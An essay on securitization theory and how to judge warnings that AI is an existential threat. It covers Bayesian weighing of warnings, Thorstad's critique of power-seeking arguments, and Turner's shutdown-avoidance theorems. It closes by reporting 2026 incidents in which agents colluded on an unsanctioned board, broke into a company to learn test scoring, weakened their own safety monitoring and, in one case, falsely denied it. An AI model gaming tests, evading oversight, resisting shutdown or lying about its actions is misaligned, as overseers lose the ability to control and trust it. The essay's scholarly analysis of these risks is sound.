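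In the 1998 book, Buzan and colleagues treat security as a particular type of politics. In their account, a securitizing actor claims that "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant" (quoted in Taureck 2006, *Securitization theory and securitization studies*). That claim may be true or false. To identify a securitization, an analyst only has to establish that somebody made the claim and that the audience accepted it. Wæver wrote in 2011 that how people handle a threat, not the threat itself, makes something a security matter (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*).

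The theory does not judge whether a threat is real, and Taureck, who now publishes as Rita Floyd, defended this. She called the theory a tool for finding out what security does, and argued that critics who wanted moral guidance from it were asking a different question. Leaving the threat's reality open also lets scholars study events as they happen. In the autumn of 2002, a scholar could record how Bush and Blair argued for war, and who agreed with them, without knowing whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If "securitization" applied only to imaginary threats, the scholar would have had to wait for the inspectors' findings before using the term for votes that had already taken place.

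Wæver is not neutral about how threats are handled. The 1998 book, as Taureck quotes it, describes security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics". This is a judgement about the response, so someone could agree with it and still think the danger is enormous. Taureck treats it as Wæver's own preference, which does not affect what the theory can describe.

### Three meanings of "constructed"

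Much of the confusion comes from the word "constructed". An introductory text from E-International Relations describes threats as "constructed as threats through language". Jef Huysmans, in a passage Taureck cites secondhand from another critic, writes of securitization as "fabricating an existential threat". Such phrases can mean that people construct an issue's status as a security matter, their picture of the danger, or the danger itself. The example of American drug policy in Campbell's *Writing Security* (1998) helps to separate these claims.

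The United States declared a "war on drugs" against illegal drugs but left alcohol and tobacco to tax and health officials. Campbell points out that legal drugs killed far more people, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference. Illegal drugs became a security matter because officials treated them as one and enough people went along. Wæver, Buzan and de Wilde, like practically everyone who uses their theory, hold that issues gain security status in this way. *‘Securitization’ revisited* similarly attributes that status to the interaction between a securitizing actor and an audience.

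Speeches, news reports and films also construct a picture of the danger, teaching people which drugs to fear. McDonald means this kind of construction when he writes that, for the Copenhagen School, issues become security issues "(or more accurately threats)" through language. E-International Relations gives the example of a migrant camp in Calais that people called "the Jungle", a name that suggests lawlessness to readers who have never been there. Campbell adds that people more readily see danger in things they can describe as alien, dirty or sick. A constructed picture isn't necessarily wrong. An epidemiologist's estimate of drug deaths is also constructed, from death certificates and statistical models, and it may be very accurate.

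Calling a securitized threat unreal could mean that the danger would not exist if people did not talk about it. This is false for drugs, because a fatal dose kills whatever anyone calls it. HIV had also infected people for decades, and killed some of them, before doctors first described AIDS in 1981. Hardly any author in this debate believes that talk creates physical hazards. Even Campbell, who writes that "Danger is not an objective condition", goes on to say that disease, accidents and political violence are matters of life and death.

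Talk can help create other dangers, though, when they depend on what people believe and intend. A healthy bank may collapse because its customers hear that it is about to collapse. Two governments may become enemies partly because each keeps calling the other an enemy, and the rivalry between the United States and China over AI could grow in this way. These dangers are still real, since the bank's customers, for example, can lose their savings.

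### Scholars who want more said about real dangers

Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, wanted "to preserve an objective core in the concept of threat". He found securitization useful for studying how governments make security policy, but he thought that Wæver's approach made threats look arbitrary, as if politicians could have chosen any others. He wrote that threats during the Cold War referred to real phenomena. He conceded that politicians make mistakes, but doubted that large numbers of them make the same mistake at once. That argument looked weaker less than two years later, after Congress and the British Parliament had both voted for war over weapons that Iraq did not have.

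Knudsen's argument about urgency is better. He complains that for Wæver the claim of urgency is "just another argument". Sometimes there really is very little time, and a democracy then has to act quickly without giving up all scrutiny. Scholars who never ask whether a claim of urgency is true will have little advice on how a parliament should respond when it is. Knudsen goes too far, however, when he accuses Wæver of "abolishing" threats by redefining them. Wæver declined to study whether the threats existed, which is different from denying that they did.

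Thierry Balzacq, himself a securitization theorist, made a similar point in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005). He observed that what people say about a typhoon doesn't change what it is, and that some threats can wreck a whole political community regardless of the language people use. He distinguished these from threats that depend on shared beliefs and institutions. Real conditions also affect whether a warning succeeds, because an audience that can see the storm coming needs less persuading. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, which Balzacq co-wrote, calls this the externalist view of context. It contrasts this with the Copenhagen School's internalist view, in which talk of security can change the situation by itself.

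Yet Balzacq does not think that a real danger automatically becomes a security issue. He and Stefano Guzzini wrote in 2015 that security status does not necessarily depend on objective or purely material conditions, a line that appears in E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory*. He therefore accepts that people construct security status but denies that they construct every danger. These positions are consistent because a typhoon can flatten a city even if its government never treated storms as a security matter.

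In Floyd's later theory, which *Symposium introduction* summarises, a securitization can be just only if the threat is real. A securitization can still occur when the threat is unreal. The American government securitized Iraq's weapons, for example, and Floyd's rule gives a reason to call that unjust.

The Copenhagen side's best reply is that somebody would then have to certify which threats are real. A scholar who does this joins the politics she is studying and lends her authority to whichever government she agrees with. Huysmans saw a problem even for scholars who certify nothing, because writing about an issue as a security matter can help to make it one. Taureck accepted in 2006 that nobody can escape this dilemma, but did not think it should stop anyone from analysing securitization. In defence of her later work, one could add that scholars also influence readers when they don't judge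 whether a threat is real. If they describe only the harm that emergency measures do, readers will probably conclude that the danger did not justify them.

### Can anyone identify a danger apart from its description?

Campbell doubts it, starting from insurance. He quotes the French scholar François Ewald, who wrote that "there is no risk in reality". Ewald meant that fires and accidents become risks only when an insurer groups people together and calculates probabilities for them. Campbell extends this to foreign policy. Modern life has too many hazards for anyone to know them all objectively, so people have to pick out some as dangers, and they do not reliably pick the deadliest. For example, many Americans considered HIV the country's main public health problem when diabetes, suicide, chronic liver disease, and pneumonia and influenza were each killing many more people.

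He also argues, more generally, that although the "world exists independently of language", "we can never *know* that", because people can conceive of the world only through language and inherited ways of interpreting it. Nobody can therefore check a description of a danger against the danger as it exists apart from any description.

Campbell's own examples are a problem for this view because they rely on death counts. If the number of deaths from diabetes were only one more interpretation, it could not show that Americans' concern about HIV was out of proportion. Campbell could fairly answer that counting also takes judgement. A doctor has to choose a main cause of death for a patient with several illnesses, and somebody decided to compare past deaths instead of how fast each disease was spreading. But this shows only that the counts could be better or worse, not that they are unconnected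 to how many people died.

People also don't need to step outside language to discover that a description is wrong. An insurer can define fire risk however it likes, but it will lose money if it ignores how often wooden houses burn. The inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion used much the same descriptions of chemical and biological weapons as Bush and Blair, and did not find the stocks. Campbell's method can help explain why so many people believed in the weapons, but he would need the same evidence as everyone else to say that the belief was false.

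Campbell's side has a stronger case about values. A virus destroys cells as a matter of biology, but it is a danger only to something that somebody cares about. Buzan told Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada that he was not sure anyone could reach "an objective conclusion about security", since people bring different values to the discussion. Some worry most about terrorism, while others think it distracts from the melting ice caps. They could agree on every casualty figure and temperature reading and still disagree about which problem should come first. People are less likely to disagree in this way about human extinction, because nearly everyone would count it as a disaster, but they can still disagree about how much to give up now to make it slightly less likely.

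### Four historical cases

History contains all four combinations of securitization and real danger, as it should if the two are separate matters. In the table, "real" means that the danger existed more or less as people described it.

| | Real danger | No real danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Securitized** | A German invasion of Britain, 1940 | Iraq's supposed weapons, 2002–2003 |
| **Not securitized** | Damage to the ozone layer, 1980s | Black holes from a particle collider, 2008 |

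A real threat does not justify everything a government does about it. In May 1940, as German forces advanced through France, the British Parliament passed a law in a single day that gave the government control over people's labour and property. In July Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion. The danger was real, but some of the government's exceptional measures were badly aimed. It interned thousands of Jewish refugees who had fled the Nazis.

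Iraq is the reverse case, in which the securitization succeeded in the United States and the weapons were not there.

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit these chemicals and later phased most of them out. They did this through public negotiation, national laws and regular reviews, without emergency powers.

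Sears would move this case to the upper row of the table, because he counted the ozone hole among the attempts at macrosecuritization that at least partly succeeded. It would stay in the same column, because reclassifying it doesn't change how chlorine reacts with ozone.

The fourth case is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and they sued to stop it. Their warning had the classic form of a securitizing move, with humanity's survival at stake, a deadline and a way out. Courts in the United States and Europe declined to intervene, and no government treated the matter as an emergency. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. This evidence is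 a good reason to think there was no danger, but the critics' defeat in court is not, since judges can also turn away people who are right.

These four cases show that a danger can be real or unreal whether or not anyone securitizes it. Governments may well securitize real dangers more often than imaginary ones, as Knudsen would expect, but the cases were chosen to illustrate the possible combinations, so they can't show how often each occurs.

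### "AI is an existential threat"

Nobody can yet say whether AI threatens human existence with the confidence that hindsight allows about the threats of 1940 or 2003. A future catastrophe has a probability, so it is more useful to ask how likely it is than simply whether it is real. Whether AI has been securitized is easier to investigate, because that depends on what audiences have accepted and what governments have done, although scholars' tests for successful securitization give different answers.

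The sentence "AI is an existential threat" can be a forecast that AI might kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It can also be a demand that governments put AI ahead of other problems, and often it is both. In a passage that Wæver quotes, Buzan expected the security label to last in debates about the environment because it both signals danger and sets priority. The phrase "existential threat" is useful to campaigners for the same reason.

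People can make the forecast or the demand without the other. An AI expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% in a survey may not favour any particular policy, and someone could sign the Statement on Superintelligence only because they worry about jobs. Bernie Sanders made both the forecast and the demand in his Senate speech.

The forecast and the demand need different evidence. Someone who doubts the forecast should look at what AI systems can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and whether developers can keep them under control. Someone who doubts the demand might accept the forecast but object that the proposed measures would fail or cost too much. Hobson and Corry's warning about a global security elite is an objection to the demand, and it could be right even if AI were about to kill everyone. Likewise, proof that the chance of extinction was 10% would not show that governments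 should bomb data centres.

When a speaker doesn't separate the forecast that AI threatens human existence from the call for a ban, listeners tend to accept or reject both. They may dismiss the forecast because they dislike the ban, or support a ban they have hardly examined because they find the forecast convincing.

The forecast and the demand can also affect each other. A warning about AI makes a catastrophe more likely if officials respond by racing to build it before a rival does, and less likely if companies respond by spending more on safety. A forecaster has to allow for such reactions. But once somebody has built a powerful AI system, whether it escapes human control will depend on how it works and what safeguards surround it, not on whether anyone calls it a threat.

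## Can a securitization analysis show how likely an AI catastrophe is?

A securitization analysis can help people decide how far to trust a warning about AI, but it doesn't show how AI systems behave, so it usually gives only indirect help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It helps more directly when a framing changes what people do, for example by making governments hurry to build AI before a rival does.

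### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin and ignoring the evidence for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of a smoking ban introduced by the Nazis. The ban's Nazi history is irrelevant because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Similarly, AI companies may attract investors by describing their products as immensely powerful, but this does not make the products safe.

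A belief's origin can still bear on whether it is true, and for this reason McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, denies that the genetic fallacy exists. He imagines a driver who thinks the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". The driver then learns from a friend that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, so the needle moves freely. The driver should stop believing that the tank is full, but has no reason to believe that it is empty. In another version, the factory installed the float wrongly, so the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, and the reading is evidence of an empty tank. Philosophers say that the cut wire undercuts the driver's belief, while the faulty float also rebuts it.

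Most unreliable sources are like the gauge with the cut wire. Klement points out that wishful thinking and fortune-telling toys produce true beliefs as well as false ones. To treat a source's claim as evidence for the opposite, one would have to show that the source tends to be wrong. Such sources are rare, although Klement suggests teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

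What first leads someone to a belief may also have nothing to do with the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail, and he later confirmed the idea by experiment. The dream doesn't weaken the experimental evidence. Similarly, a computer scientist may have begun to worry about AI after seeing a film, but if she now has an argument based on how developers train their models, a critic has to answer that argument.

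Most people can't assess such arguments themselves, however, and have to decide whom to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, accepts that the origin of a claim matters in this situation. His essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't work out the best move themselves trust the computer's choice because they know how it searches for one. By the same reasoning, people who can't assess a warning about AI may ask how an AI company's chief executive came to issue it.

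### How much is a warning worth?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to answer this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then hears an expert warn about it. Suppose also that the expert would give this warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the expert would warn in 90 of them. The expert would also warn in 270 of the other 900. The danger would therefore be real in 90 of the 360 cases with a warning, or 25%. As a formula:

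0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

Now suppose the expert runs a company that profits from talk of immensely powerful AI, and would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The expert would give 900 warnings in the 1,000 cases, and the danger would be real in 90 of those 900. That is 10%, the same as the listener's estimate before the warning.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Belief in the danger after a warning |
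|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 4% |

The last row corresponds to the wrongly installed float. It might describe companies that keep quiet when their models are dangerous, because they fear regulators, and boast about danger when their models are harmless. Some companies may behave like this, but a critic would need evidence that they do. A profit motive alone is more likely to put a company in the second or third row.

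A listener who moved from 10% to 25% because of the expert's warning, and then found out about the expert's incentives, should go back to 10%. The listener has only given up the support that the warning provided, and has no new reason to think that AI is safe, even though the change may feel like learning that AI is safer than it seemed.

A self-interested company's warning does not change the weight of other evidence. Suppose a laboratory test result is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That result would raise the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 36%, with or without the warning.

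All the numbers in this example are invented. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) criticises false precision in this debate, because surveys of AI experts collect personal judgements, whereas the odds of a coin toss rest on repeated trials. That criticism applies to the 10% and the 30% too, but the main result doesn't depend on the exact figures. If people would give a warning equally often whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change how likely anyone thinks it is to be true, whatever they believed before.

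A securitization analysis can help with the second column of the table. It may show that a speaker gains money, authority or attention from an emergency, and so might have warned of one regardless of the evidence. But many people benefit from saying things they have good reason to believe, so the critic also has to show that this speaker would probably have said the same if the evidence had been different.

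How much weight a warning deserves varies from one speaker to another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. Klement would rightly say that making a sacrifice for a position does not make it correct. But it does make the speaker less likely to be pretending, so Hinton's warning deserves more weight than one that helps to sell a product, though he could still be sincere and mistaken.

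The number of people who give a warning matters less if they did not reach their views independently. If two experts were each as reliable as the one in the table's first row, and reached their views independently, their warnings together would raise a belief from 10% to 50%. If the second expert's only reason was trust in the first, the second warning would add nothing. Many people who sign statements about AI have read the same few books and talked to one another. Securitization scholars could help establish how many independent judgements a long list of signatures represents.

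### The same test for people who deny the danger

Sociologists of science have a rule that keeps this kind of analysis from favouring one side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, earlier sociologists such as Robert Merton thought natural science was exempt from the social influences they saw in other beliefs. They tended to look for bias or self-interest only when a theory had failed. In the 1970s, Barry Barnes and David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh objected to this difference in treatment. Bloor's principle of symmetry, quoted in the lecture notes *Strong Programme*, is that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs".

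Anyone who explains warnings about AI by the speakers' interests should therefore do the same for denials. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, who doubted speculative predictions about AI while he was Meta's president of global affairs. Meta develops AI and had reason to fear strict rules. Suppose a company would reassure the public 90% of the time if AI were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. Its reassurance should lower a 10% estimate of the probability that AI is dangerous to about 4%. If the company would reassure the public 90% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%.

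Scholars have interests too. Researchers who study discrimination by present-day AI compete for funding and attention with those who study extinction. Securitization scholars build careers on finding cases of securitization, and another of Bloor's rules is that sociologists must apply their methods to themselves. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His job is a reason to check the article's reasoning carefully, but it does not show that the reasoning is mistaken.

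Bloor's approach has had many critics, including the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, who objected that it overlooks how much scientists rely on nature, rather than social pressure, to test their findings. The objection matters less for a reader who borrows only the principle of symmetry. Applying the same test to both sides doesn't mean that they have equally strong incentives or equally good evidence. After discounting the claims that people would have made anyway, the reader still has to examine the evidence.

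### When the framing changes the danger

Futerman and Leicht feared that talk of national survival would help bring about what it predicted. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how such talk could also weaken safety standards. During the Cold War, analysts worked out how much risk a society would accept from nuclear systems, and defence systems still have to meet standards based on such limits. Governments have not agreed on similar limits for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have set their own risk tolerances. The paper argues that a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks have distorted these tolerances. It predicts a race to the bottom in which the armed forces adopt AI models that would fail the usual safety standards.

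This argument is about what AI would do in weapons and other critical systems, so someone can accept it without believing that AI threatens human existence. But the same pressure could make developers spend less time checking whether they can control their most advanced models.

To estimate how a new framing affects the chance of a catastrophe, one needs to know how much it changes the chance of a race and how likely a catastrophe is with and without a race. Suppose the framing raises the chance of a race from 40% to 60%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5% without a race and 15% with one. The overall chance of a catastrophe would rise from 9% to 11%. A securitization scholar could help estimate the framing's effect on the chance of a race. The scholar would have to learn the chance of a catastrophe in each case from somebody else, because it depends on the technology and on how carefully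 people develop it.

It is also hard to establish how much warnings of an AI catastrophe have contributed to investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which argued that talk of doomsday fuels competition between countries and encourages investment. They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have attracted both investors and people who worried about where AI was heading.

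People who argue that extinction warnings are dangerous because they speed up a race to build advanced AI should be careful about calling the risk of extinction imaginary. If advanced AI could never cause a catastrophe, the race would still waste money and might start a war, but it could not make people lose control of AI.

### Who infers that the danger is unreal?

Securitization theory doesn't require scholars to deny that AI is dangerous, and several who have written about AI or extinction, including Sears and Futerman, have taken the danger seriously. Hobson and Corry criticise the idea of existential security but leave open whether it would lead to "necessary emergency measures of a collective kind" against catastrophic threats.

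Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that "securitizing an issue does not imply that it truly endangers a state's survival". They do not say that the danger from AI is unreal. Guo and Zhang describe narratives of existential risk as securitizing moves. They use the theory to explain how AI reached the political agenda, and they do not estimate the risk.

None of these authors argues that AI is safe because somebody has securitized it. They are too few to show how common this argument is, especially in opinion columns and on social media. But a critic who accuses securitization scholars in general of arguing this way should be able to name some who do.

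Writers who don't use the theory come closer. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953 American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies draw attention to future dangers so that politicians will worry less about present ones. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed it, and he suspects they had another purpose. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened their profits.

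Kayser-Bril says that the executives rely more on images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, though he doesn't say outright that AI could never destroy civilisation. He spends the rest of the article on their motives. C. S. Lewis used the term "Bulverism" for a similar habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how the opponent came to be so silly. Such an explanation may be right, but it isn't evidence that the opponent is wrong.

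Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the harm they did, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, and Kayser-Bril says the same of nuclear power. If executives normally minimise danger, it is surprising when AI executives announce that their own products might kill everyone. They may be worried, or they may have found a better way to avoid regulation, as Kayser-Bril thinks. But he offers no direct evidence of such a plan and qualifies his account with "perhaps" and "more likely". His account also would not explain the warnings from academics who have no AI company to protect.

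Loi and colleagues, also writing for AlgorithmWatch, say they take the long-term risks seriously. They think human rights violations could lead to the collapse of civilisation by weakening democracies, which would then fail to cooperate against threats to their existence. They consider this about as plausible as a collapse caused by misaligned AI. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable and to letting calculations about future generations override the rights of people alive now. They also see existential risk as a convenient concern for companies because it does not threaten current profits. That may be true of research grants for AI safety, but a ban on superintelligence would stop the companies from building what their investors are paying for.

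*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and colleagues, is more careful than its title, which sounds like a flat denial. The essay says that forecasts become impractical as they reach further into the future and that debate should focus on real challenges. It then asks what would have to happen for a rogue AI to cause extinction, which is the right question for anyone who wants to know how likely that is.

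### Do critics engage the premises?

Swoboda and colleagues complain that criticism of claims about existential risk is common in the media, but that hardly any scholars have developed it rigorously. This is a fair complaint about someone who concludes that the danger is small after discussing only the people who warn of it, but not about a scholar who asks what emergency measures would do to democracy and draws no conclusion about the danger.

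The complaint is also less true than it was. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines the chain of claims behind two of that year's best-known warnings, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chain starts with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and continues to superintelligence and then lethal misalignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one step of the chain more closely.

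Thorstad starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which has six premises. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents, and they will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans. Their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

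The estimate from an argument like this depends on how likely each premise is. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If a critic gave good reasons to lower the fourth premise, about power-seeking, to 20%, the total would fall to under 7%. Learning that the argument's author had a grant from a safety organisation would not change any of these numbers.

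Thorstad criticizes the appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all want power because it helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful but thinks little follows from this. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

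One defence of that stronger claim is that training can give AI the wrong goals. For example, researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand human instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

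This is the weakest part of his paper. A model can describe the right action in a conversation and still act differently during a task, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. His comparison with the bank has a similar problem, since he grew up among people who taught him to care about others, and the two sides disagree about whether training does the same for AI.

He is more convincing about the mathematical defence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about power, which they defined as an agent's average ability to get what it might want:

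Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

*s* is the agent's present situation, and V\* is the most reward it could collect from there. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the present situation, because power concerns the future. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

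Turner and colleagues showed that situations with more options give an agent at least as much power under most goals. "Most" here means that if one swaps the rewards between outcomes in a set of goals, at least as many of the new versions favour the situation with more options as favour the other. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so usually fewer versions favour it than favour continuing to run. An agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3, and everything else 2 or less, will choose shutdown. But a swap could move the 3 to any of many other outcomes, and the agent would then usually prefer to keep running.

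Thorstad objects that an agent that avoids shutdown does not necessarily seek to rule the world, so the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument depends on. (An agent that resists shutdown could still do great harm if its developers had made some other mistake.) He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so by the same counting most agents would go there and stay. Either Dreamland is an easy solution, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an intelligent agent will do.

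His last objection is that we can't infer much about which goals an agent is likely to have from the number of possible goals. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we compare helping her with robbery, blackmail, murder and many other crimes, most ways of reordering his preferences would put a crime first, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal. To predict an AI system's goals, we have to know how it learns and what its developers train it on.

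Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking by AI fail, which undercuts the claim in McBrayer's sense without showing that it is false. Readers who relied on those arguments still have a specific reason to lower their estimate of its likelihood, and defenders of the claim know which steps in the arguments they need to repair.

Swoboda and colleagues test three popular arguments against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They break this argument down into four supposed effects, such as the dominance of technology executives in policy debates, and ask whether each exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it leads to neglect of present harms. They find little support for the argument. California Governor Gavin Newsom, for instance, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks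 but signed several on deepfakes. Even if the argument succeeded, it would be a reason to talk less about extinction but would not change how likely extinction is.

The second argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society should address those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. If only particular failings count, people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which ones matter.

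The third argument, which bears directly on likelihood, is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, because it will need electricity, chips and a largely automated economy before it can do without humans. Eric Schmidt, who later came to worry about existential risk, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence, by definition, would be better than humans at planning and persuasion, and could earn money and manipulate people to get what it needed. This reply depends heavily on the definition, since a system could be brilliant at persuasion and still need years to acquire power stations and chip factories. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggests a simpler safeguard, which is not to build such a machine, and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want governments to enforce something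 very similar.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take on a whole literature. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications on AI and existential risk, of which 81 remained after they had removed duplicates and papers that did not fit. They report that many of the papers define dangerous AI by speculative properties such as consciousness, and that many calculate probabilities whose precision makes guesses look scientific. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. The review concludes that these futures are better described as "wishful-worries" than as plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. (The phrase comes from the historian David Brock, who used it for "problems that it would be nice to have".)

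The finding about material conditions does challenge the premises, since a forecast that ignores the supply of chips may be badly wrong. The criticism about consciousness matters less, because Carlsmith's argument requires agents that plan and pursue goals, which they could do without being conscious. Other parts of the review concern rhetoric. Bareis and colleagues say, for example, that stories of a sudden breakthrough create a sense of looming threat. This is true, but a breakthrough could still be sudden.

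Bareis and colleagues also conclude more than their method allows. If 81 papers argue badly for a danger, readers should give those papers little weight, but the danger may have better support elsewhere. They acknowledge that books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate this debate, but they excluded such work. Their search also predates the warnings that El Louadi examines and anything AI agents did in 2026.

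### Direct evidence from 2026

In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the Hugging Face break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. This weakens Thorstad's reply that known cases of misdirected goals involve very simple systems, because these agents were capable enough to break into a real company. It does not show that they were seeking power over humanity. In October, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its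 safety monitoring, and one agent had then falsely denied it. More reassuringly, Google reported the same month, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that its model had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to provoke sabotage. Both companies have commercial reasons to choose their words carefully, so outside investigations like METR's are especially useful. To estimate the danger from such reports, researchers would need to know how often agents behave this way, and whether they do so less as developers improve their training.
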